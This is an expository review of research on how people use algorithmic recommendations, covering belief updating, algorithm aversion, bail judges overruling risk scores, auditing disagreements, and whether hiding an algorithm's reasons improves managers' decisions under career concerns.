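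An algorithm's prediction can support opposite decisions, depending on how past patients were treated. Suppose it predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. That is a reason to treat the patient aggressively if past patients received very little treatment, but a reason to offer palliative care if they received the heaviest treatment available.

In the first of the framework's two steps, the user treats the prediction as evidence about past patients and about how well the treatment works. In the second, she uses her revised beliefs to choose a treatment. A simplified version of one of the simulations by Nyberg and colleagues, with most of the uncertainty removed, shows how this can do harm. Survival in months follows the formula

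survival = 12 − 0.1 × weight + effect × dose

For a patient who weighs 80 kg, this is 4 months plus the effect times the dose. The true effect is one month per unit of the drug, and past patients of this weight received 12 units on average, so the algorithm predicts 16 months. The doctor must choose between 10 and 20 units, and gives the higher dose only if she expects it to add more than five months.

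Without the algorithm, she correctly believes that the effect is one month per unit. She expects the higher dose to add ten months, so she gives it, and the patient lives for about 24 months. Suppose instead that she sees the prediction of 16 months but wrongly believes that past patients received 30 units. She concludes that 30 units added only 12 months, or 0.4 months per unit. She then expects the higher dose to add only four months, so she gives the lower one, and the patient lives for about 14 months. Her mistake about the past dose shortens the patient's life by ten months, even though the prediction was accurate and her reasoning was sound.

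In this example, she would choose the wrong dose only if she thought past patients had received more than 24 units, twice the true amount. Predictions can also correct a mistake. If she knew the past doses but underestimated the drug, she would learn from the same 16 months that it worked better than she had thought.

The simulations cover only one prediction at a time and use artificial data, so they don't show how long such a mistake would last. In the simplified example, the doctor expects a patient on the lower dose to live for 8 months. If a series of these patients lived for 14 months, she should question her assumptions. Nyberg and colleagues suggest finding out, before an algorithm goes into use, what its users believe about past treatment, and then simulating their decisions to see whose beliefs would do harm.

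### How people learn from results

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested people under much easier conditions than those of the biopsy model, because participants always learned whether the algorithm had been right. Each of the 240 participants worked through three tasks of ten questions with a simulated AI assistant. The assistant was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. On each question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or use the assistant's answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

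To measure how much weight each person gave their starting opinion (S in the formula above), the researchers asked before each task what the person would believe after seeing one correct answer, and after seeing one incorrect answer. Someone who starts at 60%, and says she would move to 64% after a correct answer and 54% after an incorrect one, is giving her starting opinion as much weight as nine earlier results.

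On average, people updated their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. The estimate was 0.52 of the correct distance for people whose answers to the two advance questions were consistent, and between 0.47 and 0.49 under other ways of handling the data. Because the benchmark was based on people's own answers to those questions, they reacted less to real results than their answers implied they would.

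Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Someone whose final estimate was ten percentage points higher in one task started the next about three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this a mistake because the tasks were unrelated. It was unhelpful in this experiment because everyone saw one poor, one middling and one good performance, so a good performance on one task meant a worse one was coming. But participants didn't know that. Someone who believes a well-made system tends to be good at several things has some reason to carry a little trust over, and the experiment can't show how much would have been reasonable.

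#### Reports that don't move

The average of one half could mean that everyone updates by half the right amount, or that people sometimes update fully and sometimes not at all. To separate the two possibilities, the same researchers reanalysed their data in *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, August 2026). They found that 67.3% of estimates didn't change after a result. The estimates that did change moved about 95% as far as Bayes' rule requires.

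Selecting only the estimates that changed makes people look more responsive, because it leaves out every case in which someone should have updated and didn't. This result therefore doesn't prove that people update almost perfectly once they decide to update. An unchanged estimate also doesn't prove that a person learned nothing. If she starts at 60% and gives that estimate as much weight as 40 earlier results, a correct answer should raise it by only about one point, and she may not bother to move the slider.

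Rounding probably isn't the whole explanation, however. People were more likely to change their estimates after more surprising results, but some never changed theirs in all 30 trials. Their results were as surprising as everyone else's. Their estimates stayed an average of 29.5 percentage points from the assistant's true accuracy, while the others' average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1 by the end of a task.

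Someone trying to improve a team's judgement may need to teach members who react too weakly to every result how much a result should change their minds. Members who mostly don't react may instead need something that makes them reconsider, such as a running total of the algorithm's successes and failures.

### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than they were. This older and better-known finding seems to contradict the idea that people update too little.

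In three of their five studies, participants predicted how well business students had performed, and in the other two they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's predictions or a person's, usually their own. In four of the studies, the researchers varied whether people had first seen the results of the model's predictions, a person's, both or neither. The model was always more accurate than people, whose errors were 15–29% larger for the students and 90–97% larger for the states.

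People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, which could be partly sensible. Suppose someone expects the model to be right 90% of the time and herself 70%, and gives each expectation the weight of ten observed results. She then sees the model get only 8 of 15 predictions right. Her estimate for the model falls to 68%, just below the 70% she still expects of herself, so she chooses her own predictions. She may be right only 40% of the time, but like the doctor in the biopsy model, she has seen only one side's mistakes.

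Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's results and the person's, and 610 of them saw the model do better. These 610 were still less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was clear in three of the four studies that allow the comparison. If they had expected the model to be almost perfect, they could reasonably conclude that its advantage was smaller than they had thought, but even a small advantage is a reason to choose the model. Most people who had seen the model's results chose the human predictions.

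Their confidence ratings help reconcile this result with the slow updating found by Biswas and colleagues. In the first study, people with no experience of the model rated their confidence in it at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.70 for their own predictions. Among those who saw both perform, the ratings were 2.63 and 2.66. The model's rating was less than half a point lower in this group, but that was enough to remove its lead, and Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who were equally confident in both usually chose the human. A modest change in belief can therefore cause a large change in behaviour when someone is close to switching.

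Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, but seeing a person's larger errors clearly lowered confidence in the person in only one. Feedback on people's own record may therefore help more than further evidence about the algorithm. In an experiment summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the share of managers who delegated hiring to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50% when they received feedback on how well they had chosen between job candidates.

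### Who was right when people overruled the algorithm

Researchers who want to know whether people overrule algorithms wisely must deal with the same missing outcomes that mislead the doctor. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) dealt with them in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of 62 bail judges in a large US city that used 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. The judges decided whom to release before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct (failing to appear in court or being arrested again) and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled it in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

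A judge may overrule the algorithm because she thinks it has misjudged a defendant or because she is willing to accept more risk. To separate these reasons, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in her attitude to risk would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

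Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so the researchers could not observe whether they would have committed misconduct if released. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants, and the researchers used this to estimate the missing outcomes. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 13.5%. If the trend is linear, a judge who released everyone would see it in 15%. The researchers repeated this calculation for a range of risk scores until they had an estimate for every judge's release rate.

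They concluded that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overruling it in randomly chosen cases. Compared with the algorithm at the same release rates, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a different defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

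These conclusions depend on extending the line correctly and on judges caring only about misconduct, as the law requires. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues drew the line in other ways, counted only some kinds of misconduct or looked at subgroups of defendants. Without any assumption about what the detained defendants would have done, the share of judges who were worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. Even with their method, they could estimate the share of good judges much more reliably than they could identify which judges were good.

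Studies in other fields have mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which managers who often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse employees, and in which most of doctors' departures from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But in a field experiment described in the special issue's introduction, staff at a US chain of car-parts shops could adjust the forecasts behind an algorithm's stock decisions, and profits rose by 4.92% on average. The staff helped most with products that had little sales history, where the algorithm had less to learn from.

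### Auditing disagreements

An organisation can compare its own people with its algorithm if it records, for each case, the person's first judgement, the algorithm's recommendation, the final decision and the outcome. The person must record her first judgement before she sees the recommendation. Otherwise, a case in which she changed her mind looks the same as one in which she agreed all along. The bail records had no first judgements, so they can't show how often seeing the recommendation led a judge to a better decision.

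The organisation also needs outcomes for both the recommendations people followed and those they overruled. Suppose a hiring manager initially rejects 500 applicants whom an algorithm recommends for interview. She follows the algorithm for 300 of them, and 180 prove suitable. She overrules it for the other 200, and normally nobody would learn whether they were suitable.

The manager chose which recommendations to refuse, so the algorithm's 60% success rate may not hold for those 200. The firm could interview a random 50 of them anyway. If 20 prove suitable, it can estimate that about 80 of the 200 were suitable.

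| Policy in the 500 disagreements | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always keep the manager's first judgement | 240 |
| Always follow the algorithm | 260 |
| Let the manager choose, as she did | 300 |

The manager is less accurate than the algorithm when they disagree, but she appears to know when to overrule it. The sample was only 50, though, so the true share of suitable applicants among the 200 could plausibly be from 28% to 52%, and at the top of that range she would have done slightly better by always following the algorithm.

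Employers can easily interview some applicants at random to check their judgment, but choosing people at random for surgery or jail is unacceptable. A hospital can instead look up whether the patients it sent home later received a diagnosis, although a slow-growing cancer might not appear for years. It can also ask specialists to review a random sample of cleared scans without seeing the doctor's or the algorithm's opinion. With enough doctors and patients, a hospital that assigns patients to doctors more or less at random can also use the bail study's method.

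It is simplest to start before anyone relies on the algorithm. A hospital can run a silent trial for a few months, recording the algorithm's recommendations without showing them to doctors, and compare them with the results of the biopsies the doctors order. De Véricourt and Gurkan's decision-maker always learns the truth under this arrangement. The comparison still leaves out patients whom the doctors cleared, so the hospital also needs follow-up records if the doctors and the algorithm tend to miss the same cancers. A silent trial also doesn't show which recommendations doctors would have overruled, so the hospital has to keep recording disagreements once the algorithm is in use.

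## When following the algorithm affects reputation or effort

A manager can correctly conclude that an algorithm is probably right and still refuse to follow it, because following it may make her look less competent. Economists call this interest in looking competent a career concern. Li and colleagues argue that hiding an algorithm's reasons can make decisions more accurate when the decision-maker has career concerns, though it can't do so when she wants only to be right.

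### Copying the expert

This part of the model has two types of manager. An expert always knows which part of an application is decisive, while a less skilled manager sometimes gets this wrong. They are equally good at noticing things, and each knows her own type. An evaluator, such as a department head who decides promotions, doesn't know which type a manager is and tries to infer it from her file. The file contains what the manager noticed, what she considered decisive, her first and final answers, and the algorithm's recommendation, along with its reasons if it shows them. In the basic version, managers care only about the evaluator's opinion of them.

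Suppose 40% of applicants are suitable and the non-decisive part of an application contains a positive feature 20% of the time. Attention skill is 0.8 for the managers and 0.9 for the algorithm. Comprehension skill is 0.8 for the less skilled manager, 0.9 for the algorithm and 1 for the expert.

A manager treats certificates as decisive, sees none and decides against an interview. The algorithm recommends one. Its explanation shows that it also found no certificate, but that it treats work history as decisive and found relevant experience. This is a comprehension difference. An expert should put the chance that the applicant is suitable at about 1%, and a less skilled manager should put it at 86%. If both were honest, the expert would refuse the interview and the less skilled manager would follow the algorithm, so the evaluator could tell them apart. The less skilled manager therefore refuses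 too, even though she knows this is probably a mistake.

If the algorithm hides its reasons, the expert can't rule out that it found a certificate she missed. Even if she has seen the experience and dismissed it, an unexplained yes raises her probability to 57%, so she follows the algorithm. The less skilled manager can then follow it too without revealing her type. If the two types differ in attention, both follow the algorithm whether or not it shows its reasons, because anyone can overlook a certificate.

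In both cases, the evaluator knows that less skilled managers copy experts, so he learns nothing from the final decision. Hiding the reasons changes only which decision the less skilled managers copy.

Li and colleagues write that the evaluator's opinion of the manager stays unchanged. Strictly, a visible comprehension difference should lower it before the manager decides anything, because with these values such differences are 5.6 times as common for less skilled managers. An evaluator who began with even odds that the manager was an expert would lower that probability to 15%. The manager would still have the same incentive to refuse, because refusing keeps the probability at 15% and following the algorithm would reduce it to zero.

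### What hiding the reasons gains and costs

The table gives the share of all applicants each type judges correctly.

| | Expert | Less skilled manager |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| Reasons visible, manager cares only about reputation | 99.2% | 90.6% |
| Reasons hidden, manager cares only about reputation | 97.5% | 94.8% |
| Reasons visible, manager cares only about being right | 99.2% | 95.3% |

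Hiding the algorithm's reasons raises the less skilled manager's accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. Out of 1,000 applicants, she will have a comprehension difference with the algorithm over about 61, of whom 52 are suitable. She rejects all 61 if she can see the reasons and accepts them all if she can't, so hiding the reasons makes about 44 more of her decisions correct. She gets about one or two fewer right elsewhere, because when the algorithm agrees with her decision to reject someone, she no longer sees certificates that it found but discounted.

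The expert loses 1.7 points. Out of 1,000 applicants, she accepts about 11 unsuitable ones whom she would have rejected if she had seen the algorithm's reasons. She also rejects about 6 suitable ones whose certificates she missed and the algorithm found but discounted.

Hiding the reasons therefore raises average accuracy if fewer than about 72% of managers are experts. If half are, accuracy rises from 94.9% to 96.2%. Li and colleagues prove only that there is always some share of experts below which hiding the reasons helps. Their proof very cautiously assumes that hiding the reasons could turn every expert from always right to always wrong. With these values, the proof guarantees an improvement only if fewer than about 4% of managers are experts, far below the 72% given by the exact calculation.

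Hiding the reasons restores most, but not all, of the accuracy that the less skilled manager loses because of career concerns (last row of the table).

Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the fashion retailer's allocators did better with the algorithm they couldn't understand, although overconfident troubleshooting may also have contributed.

### When the gain disappears

The result holds only if the expert follows the algorithm's unexplained yes, and she does so only when she is reasonably likely to have missed something. If the managers' attention skill were 0.9 instead of 0.8, an expert who had seen the experience and dismissed it would put the applicant's chance at 40% and refuse. The less skilled manager would then refuse too. If the reasons were hidden, the expert would lose about 1.0 points and the less skilled manager about 0.3.

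A similar problem arises if the algorithm is worse at judging what matters. With the managers' attention skill back at 0.8, the expert stops following an unexplained yes in these cases if the algorithm's comprehension skill is below about 0.87. The firm therefore needs an algorithm nearly as good as its experts at judging what matters, and experts who still overlook a fair amount.

The less skilled managers must also benefit from deferring. With the original values, hiding the reasons stops helping them once their comprehension skill exceeds about 0.94. The model requires their skill to be below the algorithm's 0.9, but a real firm might have few managers who are that much worse than its software.

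Finally, less skilled managers must be able to copy the experts. Li and colleagues point out that this may not be possible if the firm audits decisions or requires managers to document them. For example, an expert might explain convincingly why a certificate matters more than experience in this job, while a less skilled manager couldn't. Refusing the algorithm for a good reason would then improve the expert's reputation, and the less skilled manager would have less incentive to refuse. In such a firm, hiding the reasons may no longer make decisions more accurate, and it would deprive experts of a chance to prove themselves.

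### Revealing the right answer

A firm might instead tell the evaluator afterwards which decision was correct. If managers care only about reputation, this makes no difference. A less skilled manager who follows the algorithm when a comprehension difference is visible reveals her lower skill for certain, so she still prefers to refuse and hope she turns out to be right.

It can help managers who also care about being right. Let θ be the weight a manager puts on reputation, measured by the evaluator's probability that she is an expert, and 1 − θ the weight she puts on her own probability of being correct. Suppose again that half of all managers are experts. In the example above, following the algorithm makes the less skilled manager 86% likely to be right and leaves her with no reputation. If all the managers like her refuse, refusing makes her 14% likely to be right and leaves her with a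 reputation of 0.15. She prefers to refuse if

θ × 0.15 > (1 − θ) × 0.72

which is true if θ is above about 0.82. If the evaluator will learn the right answer, her expected reputation from refusing drops to about 0.08, because he will usually discover that she was wrong. She then refuses only if θ is above about 0.90. Li and colleagues prove that when reasons are visible, revealing the answer never makes decisions less accurate on average. They also prove that when career concerns are strong enough, and few enough managers are experts, hiding the reasons still helps even if the evaluator learns the answer.

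This policy could backfire if the evaluator learns outcomes only for applicants the firm interviewed. He will then see the mistakes managers made by following the algorithm but not the ones they made by refusing it, which could make a less skilled manager even more reluctant to follow it. To avoid this, the firm would need random interviews like those in the audit described earlier.

### Letting people consult the algorithm privately

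If the manager sees the algorithm's reasons but the evaluator sees only her final decision, the evaluator cannot tell whether she disagreed with the algorithm or changed her mind.

Private consultation doesn't remove career concerns completely. In the main example, an expert using the algorithm would accept about 39% of applicants and a less skilled manager using her best judgement would accept about 42%, so accepting an applicant would count slightly against a manager. To avoid this, the less skilled manager would have to reject some applicants she would otherwise accept, amounting to almost 3% of all applicants. If she rejected the ones she was least sure about, who are only 55% likely to be suitable, her accuracy would fall only from 95.3% to 95.1%. The expert's accuracy would stay at 99.2%, and both would do better than they would with hidden reasons.

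These figures assume, as Li and colleagues do, that managers settle on the pattern of decisions that loses the least accuracy. Their proof that private consultation helps covers only the case where positive features are equally common in the decisive and non-decisive places. With their other assumptions added, the proof applies to very few managers. If positive features appeared in each place 40% of the time and the other values stayed the same, the less skilled manager's comprehension skill would have to be between about 0.898 and 0.9 for the proof to apply. The calculation above suggests that the benefit extends well beyond that range, but it is one example rather than a proof.

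Private use may also conflict with disclosure rules. Li and colleagues cite a Texas law that requires health practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. They also cite a New York City rule that requires employment agencies to give notice before screening candidates with an automated tool and to disclose which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. Neither rule clearly requires a manager to show her boss each time she changed her mind, so a firm might be able to disclose that it uses an algorithm while keeping individual consultations private.

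### Evidence that people care how they look

People who use AI at work have some reason to worry about their reputations. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found in four experiments with 4,439 people that participants expected others to judge them less competent and less motivated if they used AI, and that others did judge AI users this way. A poster on the same research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), reports that in a hiring task with real incentives, participants who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire people who did.

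People can be penalized for using AI even when their work is the same. In an experiment described in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers assessed identical code and rated an engineer's competence 9% lower if they believed the engineer had used AI to write it. Patients may react similarly. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people assessed advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to make an appointment with the doctors who used it.

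These studies are about using AI at all, whereas the model is about changing one's mind after an AI disagrees. Two experiments by David Almog are much closer to that situation. In both, people sorted 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". They chose an answer, saw the AI's, and could switch if the two differed. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

In the first experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers and told them that a human resources specialist would help decide which of them to invite back at double the pay. The specialist would see how many of each freelancer's final answers were correct and, for some freelancers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the freelancers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI.

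| | Switching hidden from the specialist | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Freelancers who knew that the specialist would see their switching followed the AI less and were less accurate. They didn't become better at choosing when to follow it. Almog found that randomly cancelling 14% of the other group's switches would have produced about the same results. No freelancer working alone was more accurate than the AI, so most had much to gain by switching more often.

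Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their strong record made no difference. Some said that this had only raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. When workers chose which quality their public feedback would emphasise, 25.8% of those who expected it to reveal how much they had relied on the AI chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% of those whose reliance was hidden.

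Almog then asked returning workers to score one another, and paid them according to how well the people they favoured performed. One extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about 1 point, and one extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36. In Almog's model of the task, a worker who wants a high score should switch only if

confidence in own answer < AI's accuracy − penalty for switching

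If an AI is right 85% of the time, a person should switch to its answer whenever she is less than 85% sure of her own. A penalty of 0.36 for switching lowers that threshold to 49%.

The scorers may have been fair, because someone whose first answers are often wrong will disagree with the AI more often and so have more chances to switch. Frequent switching could therefore indicate weaker ability, as it does in Li and colleagues' model. It is much less clear that switching should count against someone who will have the same AI next time.

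The second experiment removed the career incentive. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people earned a bonus if one randomly chosen answer was correct, and learned the result on a short video call with a researcher. The researcher's opinion couldn't affect their pay, and they had no reason to expect to meet again. Half knew that the researcher would also compare their use of the AI with the average. This group switched in 71.8% of disagreements, compared with 78.7% for the others, and had an accuracy of 78.2%, compared with 80.9%. In an exploratory analysis, the effect appeared mainly among participants from ethnic minorities, and white participants showed no response.

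This suggests that embarrassment alone may stop people from following an algorithm. If so, a firm couldn't solve the problem just by changing how it decides promotions.

Both experiments support the model's assumption that reputation affects whether people follow an algorithm, but they give less support to hiding the algorithm's reasons. The AI showed only its answer. According to the model, people should be able to follow such an algorithm without harming their reputation, provided that the most skilled people would usually follow it too. The AI was more accurate than every freelancer, yet the freelancers still switched less when the specialist could see them switch. Hiding the switching made them more accurate, which favours letting people consult the algorithm privately.

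Disagreement with an AI can also damage a professional's reputation among clients. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) reports an experiment led by Penn State researchers in which 135 adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended a type of therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant. When the assistant disagreed, participants thought the medical question was more uncertain and the doctor was lazier. When it agreed, they found the doctor's recommendation more credible. Both effects appeared only among participants to whom Dr. Alex seemed human.

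Patients may think less of a doctor if the algorithm visibly contradicts her, so a doctor who worries about this may be tempted to agree with it even when she has good grounds not to. The manager in the model has the opposite incentive. The researchers also give the opposite advice about reasons, suggesting that doctors explain why an AI might have disagreed, for example because its data came mostly from a different population. They didn't test this, and the doctor would need to know something about the algorithm's reasons or its training to give such an explanation.

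### Whether to check again

Hidden reasons can also affect how hard people work. Li and colleagues give an example in which a decision-maker can spend time or another resource re-examining the evidence before deciding.

The manager from the earlier hiring example has a comprehension skill of 0.82 and an attention skill of 0.819. She considers certificates decisive, has found nothing in either part of the application and has said no. This time the algorithm has a comprehension skill of 0.70 and an attention skill of zero, so it never finds anything and its answer is always no. The only information it gives her is which part of the application it treats as decisive. The table shows how much a second look would raise her chance of making the right decision.

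| What she knows about the algorithm | Gain from checking again |
|---|---|
| It considers certificates decisive | 3.9 percentage points |
| It considers work history decisive | 1.8 points |
| Only that it said no | 3.1 points |

A second look can change her decision only if she finds a certificate. It helps more if the algorithm also treats certificates as decisive, as it does in 63% of these cases. Suppose she thinks a second look is worth the trouble only if it raises her accuracy by at least 2.5 points. If she can see the algorithm's reasons, she checks again only when it treats certificates as decisive. If she can't see them, she always checks, because a second look gains her 3.1 points on average. That is more than the average gain of 2.4 points when she can see the reasons.

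The result reverses if checking takes more effort. If she needed a gain of 3.5 points to make checking worthwhile, she would still check in 63% of cases when the reasons are visible, but never when they are hidden. A firm would have to know how much effort checking takes its staff before it could expect to benefit from hiding the reasons.

Even when hidden reasons lead to more checking, they leave the manager worse off. If we subtract 2.5 points for each check, she gains an average of 0.9 points with visible reasons and 0.6 with hidden ones. The extra accuracy comes from checks she would have considered a waste of time if she had known more. This may suit an employer or a patient, who benefits from the accuracy without doing the work.

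Li and colleagues prove the result only for an algorithm that detects nothing or almost nothing. Nobody would buy such an algorithm, and in the example it agrees with the manager every time. The example therefore proves that hidden reasons can encourage effort, but gives little idea of how often they would with a useful algorithm.

### Weighing the case for hiding reasons

Li and colleagues conclude that organisations might benefit from "strategic opacity". The best argument for it is that people sometimes reject good advice to protect their reputations, and applicants or patients suffer as a result. It also doesn't depend on deception, since the manager and the evaluator in the model both know that the reasons are hidden and draw the correct conclusions from what they can see.

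The main practical objection to hiding the reasons is that people need them to notice when an algorithm has gone wrong. Suppose the algorithm's comprehension skill in the main example falls from 0.9 to 0.7, perhaps because the jobs have changed, and nobody notices. If the reasons are hidden, managers go on following it. The less skilled manager's accuracy falls to 90.9%, about the same as with visible reasons, but the expert's falls to 94.2%, compared with 99.2% with visible reasons. Hiding the reasons would now raise average accuracy only if fewer than about 7% of managers were experts. Experts who could see the reasons would also be the most likely to notice that the algorithm had started to give weight to the wrong things.

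An applicant who wants to contest a rejection needs reasons too. If a manager rejected him because of an algorithm's unexplained recommendation, she can't tell him what to correct or whether the algorithm misread his application. The New York City rule would give him only a general list of what the tool assesses. A patient who asks why her doctor changed a diagnosis would have the same problem.

Hiding an algorithm's reasons also makes it harder to assign responsibility. After a bad decision, an investigator would want to know whether the manager had ignored a warning, accepted a poor argument or reasonably trusted a tool with a good record. If she saw only a yes, she could not have done either of the first two. The firm should then bear more of the blame, because it chose to hide the reasons and so prevented her from seeing the error.

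A firm could meet some of these objections by recording the reasons without displaying them. An auditor who has no say in promotions could check them regularly, and the firm could release them to anyone who appealed. But if the manager expected her evaluator to read them eventually, following the algorithm in a comprehension difference could again damage her reputation.

The same separation of roles would let the manager see the reasons herself, because the career-concerns argument requires only that the person who judges her doesn't find out when she deferred to the algorithm. Private consultation is therefore a better first choice than hiding the reasons from her, where it is lawful and someone independent can review the records. Hiding them is easier to justify where a firm can't keep consultations private, has good evidence that staff are rejecting sound advice to protect their reputations,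 and tests the algorithm often enough to find faults that its users can no longer see.
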